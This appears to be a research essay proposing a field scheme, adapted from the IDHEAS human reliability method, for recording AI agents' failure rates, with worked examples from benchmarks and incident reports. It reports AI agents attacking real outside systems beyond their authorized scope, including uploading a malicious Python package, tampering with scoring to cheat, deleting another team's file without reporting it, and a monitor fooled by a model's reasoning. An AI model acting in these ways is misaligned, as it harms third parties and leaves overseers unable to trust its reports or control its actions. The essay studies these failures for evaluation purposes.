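Nobody appears to have used IDHEAS to record the errors of AI systems. Most work that combines the two uses AI to analyze human performance. In *KRAIL* (2024), a language model helps estimate base human error probabilities with IDHEAS, and Hildebrandt and Arigi had a model analyze a reactor crew's work. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems* (2024) covers systems that contain AI, but is mainly about how the AI affects the reliability of the people who work with it. The consultancy Human Reliability points out that SHERPA, an established method for predicting errors, has always allowed analysts to name a non-human agent as the one doing a task.

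*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) is the closest existing work to the record proposed below. It sorts agents' errors into four groups, one for each cognitive function an agent can fail to perform. In one of its examples, an agent misunderstands what a subscription plan is and so never writes the code to bill customers every month. The categories describe visible flaws in output or behavior and do not imply a human-like mental state. The same is true of the record below, but its design is new and untested.

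### The fields

The first seven fields are the columns of IDHEAS-DATA, slightly adapted. The other six record things that hardly matter for human errors or that IDHEAS-DATA puts in a note.

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| 1. Attribute | The circumstance that varied, such as the number of files to read |
| 2. Failure mode | The function and, if the evidence allows, the processor |
| 3. Error rates | Failures divided by opportunities, at each level of the attribute |
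| 4. Task and error | What the system had to do and what counted as failing |
| 5. Measure of the attribute | Files, turns, words |
| 6. Other factors and uncertainty | Other difficulties, and doubts about the coding |
| 7. Reference | The source and the version of the test |
| 8. Model version | The exact release |
| 9. Tools and test setup | The software around the model, what it keeps in memory, and any limits on steps, tokens or time |
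| 10. Sampling settings | Reasoning effort and randomness of the output |
| 11. Trials and failures | Counts, with the number of different items and of repeats per item |
| 12. Grader | A person, a program or a model, and what the grader could see |
| 13. Possible prior exposure | Whether the items were public before the model's training ended |

Field 7 includes the test version because tests change. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), the maintainers of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark changed its scoring on April 14, 2026 and republished 15 of its games, so results from before and after that date are not comparable.

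The grader affects which failures enter the record. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use, a model assigns failures to 11 modes, but only for answers that cover less than 75 percent of the required claims. If an agent misreads one document and still passes, the labels omit that error. A model's reasoning can also mislead a grader. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed a serious incident because the monitor read the model's reasoning and accepted its explanation.

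ARC-AGI-3 divides its games in a way that is convenient for recording exposure. *Schema* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that only the organizers run, and 55 private ones for a competition. A row based on the public games would need a warning that the model may have been trained on them.

### Three rows for understanding

The rows below come from three different jobs. In the customer-service runs labelled by Barke and colleagues, agents misread what a tool had returned. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), coding agents changed a program before exploring it adequately. The third row comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package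 to the public repository for Python software while repeatedly calling its surroundings a simulation.

| Field | Customer service | Code editing | Cybersecurity exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Barke and colleagues | *IDE-Bench* | Anthropic |
| Failure mode | Understanding (U3) | Understanding (U4-1) | Understanding (U1-1) |
| Error | Misreads a tool's output | Edits before exploring enough | Does not treat signs of the real internet as real |
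| Attribute | None varied | None varied | Earlier context present or absent |
| Trials and failures | 8 of 115 runs | 1,998 of about 5,900 runs | About 99% of outputs in context, 21% in isolation |
| Opportunity | One run | One run | One tool output |
| System | Customer-service agent | Several models pooled | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Grader | People | – | Models, with human spot checks |
| Other factors | Some requests were incomplete | Other failure modes in the same runs | The prompt was false |
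| Still to enter | Model version, settings, exposure | Results by model, grader, settings, exposure | Settings, exposure |

Each entry in the second row of the table is a choice about how to classify a failure. An agent that misreads an output may have skipped the relevant line, which would be a failure of detection. Misreading is classified here as a failure of understanding because the label refers to how the agent interpreted the output. Premature editing corresponds to the NRC's failure mode for stopping data collection too early, but a coder could reasonably call it a bad decision about when to start editing. Dismissing signs that the internet was real matches the NRC's failure mode for dismissing critical data.

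Coding agents edited prematurely in 63.0 percent of failed runs, and 53.8 percent of all runs failed. Multiplying the two gives a premature-editing rate of about 34 percent across all runs. This is a minimum, because agents may also have edited too early in runs that succeeded.

The third row needs the most caution. Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly judged outputs to be real in its reasoning in only three cases, or 1.1 percent. If "not recognized as real" counts as failure, context has a weight of 99/21, or 4.7. But the isolated copies were asked directly, while the original model didn't have to consider the question, and in 27 percent of cases it didn't. Counting only the outputs it called simulated gives 72/21, or 3.4. Part of the environment really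 was simulated, so some of the 21 percent may not be errors. The denominator is also unclear, because three cases at 1.1 percent imply about 270 outputs, but the run had more than 1,800 actions.

An analyst could file the three rows together but could not average them, because they count different things. The first counts errors that decided a run's outcome, the second counts any occurrence in a failed run, and the third counts single outputs in one run of one model. The first two also don't record how many opportunities for error there were.

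### Failed understanding or failed decisionmaking

The third row assumes that Mythos 5 misunderstood its situation. In July 2026, Anthropic took much the same view, describing the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures by models that believed their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward carrying on, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they wrote. A coder reading the same transcripts would probably have recorded a failure of understanding in July, and might well have recorded a failure of decisionmaking in September.

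An experiment helps separate them. If a false belief caused the action, correcting the belief should stop it. Anthropic went back to action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, edited the preceding output to make the internet look more real, and let the model continue many times. The model said the target might be real in about 88 percent of continuations, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent, as before.

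If both figures describe the same continuations, the model went ahead in 38 to 51 percent of those in which it acknowledged the risk. The lower bound assumes that it went ahead in all of the 12 percent in which it did not acknowledge the risk, which leaves 33 of the other 88. The upper bound assumes that it went ahead in none of them, which gives 45 of 88. This is close to the rate needed for decisionmaking in IDHEAS, where a failure presupposes correct understanding.

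It is not quite that quantity, because saying that a target might be real is weaker than believing it is. Belief did affect what Mythos 5 did once there was no room for doubt. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The row should list both functions, understanding because the model discounted the evidence, and decisionmaking because it proceeded when real harm was possible.

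The other models need different codes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. The model almost never checked that assumption, which points to a decisionmaking failure, specifically in getting an action authorized (DM6). An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it realized its mistake. Understanding is the natural code, but when Anthropic reran parts of that transcript, the model mostly kept attacking, which weakens the case for that code.

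The assessment also gives an error rate at each level of a graded attribute, which is rare in AI research. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied the number of turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Turns since the reminder | Stopped | Did not stop | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 4.5 |
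| 2 | 45% | 55% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 6 |

The AI pattern resembles the interruption data of Altmann and colleagues, where a 22-second interruption had a weight of 7. But the AI pattern comes from one model that was already well into a harmful course of action, so the weight may be quite different for an ordinary instruction in ordinary work.

### When the score is not a success rate

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on an adapted one. If a coder entered these results as failure rates of 29.7 and 0 percent, calculating the weight would involve dividing by zero.

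The bigger mistake would be to treat the scores as success rates. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's own paper, defines them by how few actions the system needs compared with people. The score for a completed level is

z = min{(human actions ÷ AI actions)², 1.15}

and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 6 weighing six times as much as level 1. *OPINE-World* (2026) gives the rest of the formula, under which the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average over games. Very different records of failure can therefore produce a score near 70:

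| Performance on six-level games | Levels failed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes every level with 20% more actions than the human baseline | None | 69% |
| Matches the baseline on five levels and fails the last | 1 in 6 | 71% |
| Matches the baseline in seven games of ten and finishes no level in the other three | 3 in 10 | 70% |

Because of the cap, a score of 100 percent means that GPT-6.2 Astra completed every level on the adapted setup, and a score of 70.3 percent means that it completed at least 70.3 percent of the levels, by weight, on the standard one. The weighted failure rates therefore differ by between 0 and 29.7 percentage points. The coder needs the number of completed levels to say where in that range the difference falls.

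There is probably a context effect, since the setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games when the company made both changes. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change, so even with proper failure counts, the two changes would yield one combined weight, like the NRC's 1990 figures for a poor interface and scattered workplaces.

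Memory also interacts with sampling settings, so a row that left out either field would be misleading. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent, with 35.2 percent at no effort. On the adapted setup, all its scores fell between 96.7 and 99.9 percent.

It is harder to say which function failed on the standard setup. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs results on this benchmark. If so, many of the failures would be in detection. ARC Prize observes that once the leading models "understand" a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people, which suggests failures in understanding instead. Deciding between the two would require the records of individual games.

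### How AI data differ from human data

Repeated trials are much easier to get from a model than from a reactor crew. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding about 3,000 times in a row. No nuclear plant could supply 3,000 crews for one scenario, but an evaluator can often run a short task that many times. Long tasks can be expensive to repeat. One run of GPT-6 Astra through the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

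Many runs can also contain little information. Anthropic notes that drawing more samples from the same points in a transcript would hardly improve its precision, because the results are so highly correlated. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials is

n_effective = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* the number of repeats per item, and ρ the correlation between repeats. With 20 items, 50 repeats of each and a correlation of 0.5, a thousand runs are worth about 39. This is why field 11 asks for items and repeats separately.

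Copies of a model share its weaknesses, too. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same exercise all attacked the same real company. The Gradient Institute (2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among the ways that groups of AI agents fail. The problem is most serious when one copy checks another. If each copy misses 1 percent of errors, the chance that both miss the same one is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

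If two copies of an AI model each fail on 1 percent of the items they check, both will fail on the same item 0.01 percent of the time when their failures are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.5 percent, about 50 times as high. The NRC's practice of dividing an error rate by 5 for each missing kind of check would be hard to defend for AI without measuring that correlation, which requires a list of the items each copy failed, not just the totals.

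Human error rates can stay useful for decades, but a failure rate measured on one AI model may not hold for the next version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. The weights, which measure how much a given condition multiplies the failure rate, might last longer. An evaluator could test this by repeating the reminder experiment on each new version. If three turns still multiplied the failure rate by about 6, the old weights would be worth keeping even when the rates had to be replaced.

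P_t is easier to measure for an agent than for a crew because evaluators set limits on the agent's steps, tokens or hours. Entries in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, for example, have nine hours. Evaluators know the limit exactly, unlike the time available in a reactor accident, and can raise it to see how the results change. Suppose 90 of 100 runs succeed with a generous limit, but 18 of those 90 need more than 50 steps. With a limit of 50 steps, P_c is 10 percent, P_t is 18/90, or 20 percent, and the total failure rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent.

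Published scores often combine the two. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a timeout in the program that checks the answer earns zero reward. The timeout may not be the agent's error, so the record should list it separately.

### Why cheating does not fit

The security company Gray Swan publishes figures that look ideal for such a record. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps its test items private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December 2026 rates ranging from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

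These rates have real denominators, but they do not measure lapses of ability. An agent that tampers with a scoring program may have read the task correctly, understood how the scoring works and carried out its plan without error. IDHEAS would have to call this a failure of decisionmaking, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would then appear to make bad decisions in most of its work. That figure would be the wrong evidence for predicting how often the model chooses the wrong one of two honest methods.

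The usual remedies differ as well. Clearer displays help an operator who misreads a gauge, whereas stricter instructions can reduce cheating by AI models, though unreliably. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that stricter prompts cut the cheating rate across 22 models from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models showed signs of the opposite effect.

An agent may still cheat because it cannot do the task. Rerunning the scenario with the shortcut closed would help show whether it can. If the agent then does the job properly, the original failure was one of conduct. If it fails, the record needs two entries, one for conduct and one for inability. Cheating rates belong in a separate table with their own attributes, such as whether the prompt forbids the shortcut.

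Leaving cheating out of the record altogether would make the failure rates in the remaining rows too low. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved only 26.1 percent of tasks without cheating. A coder who counted every pass as a success would enter a failure rate of 58.5 percent instead of 73.9 percent.

### A test of the scheme

All this coding is worth the trouble only if it predicts something. The natural rival is to group results by type of task, so that a new coding benchmark is forecast from older coding benchmarks. A fair comparison could run as follows:

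1. Choose about 20 benchmarks of several types and run the same models on all of them, with the same setup and settings.
2. Have two coders label the failures in the runs by function, and count the opportunities for each function.
3. Hold out one benchmark. For its items, the coders estimate the opportunities and attributes from the task descriptions alone, without seeing any results.
4. Predict each model's failure rate on the held-out benchmark in both ways and compare the predictions with what happened.
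5. Repeat for every benchmark.

Grouping by task predicts that a model will fail as often as it did, on average, on the other benchmarks of that type. Grouping by function builds the prediction from the item's opportunities:

P(fail) = 1 − (1 − p_D)^n_D × (1 − p_U)^n_U × (1 − p_DM)^n_DM × (1 − p_E)^n_E × (1 − p_T)^n_T

Each *p* is the model's failure rate per opportunity for one function, and each *n* is the number of opportunities. Suppose a model fails at 0.5 percent of detections, 2 percent of interpretations and 1 percent of actions. On an item with ten files to read, five things to interpret and ten actions to take, its predicted failure rate is 22 percent. If the model failed on 35 percent of items in other coding benchmarks and fails on 25 percent of items in this one, the prediction based on functions is closer than the one based on other coding benchmarks. The formula assumes that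 any error makes the whole item fail, so the rates should count only errors from which the agent did not recover.

Each failure and each opportunity for failure needs its own label, rather than one label for the whole benchmark, because different models can fail the same test in different cognitive functions. On a spatial memory test in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, weaker models made more errors in basic reading and instruction-following, while the top models' errors were more often in tracking the state of the task.

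Two more predictors would make the result easier to interpret. The first is function combined with graded attributes, since the earlier results for broad categories suggest that function alone will predict poorly. The second is a single difficulty rating for each item, which had most of the predictive power of the full ability profile in Zhou and colleagues' tests. If function with attributes did not predict failures better than that rating, the scheme might still help developers decide what to repair, but there would be no reason to use it to forecast failures.

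The strength of the evidence would depend on the number of benchmarks rather than the number of runs. If the two groupings were equally good, one of them would do better on 15 or more of 20 benchmarks only about 4 percent of the time. Coding 100 runs from each of 20 benchmarks would take one person about 740 hours at the pace of Barke and colleagues' annotators, who spent about 22 minutes per trace.
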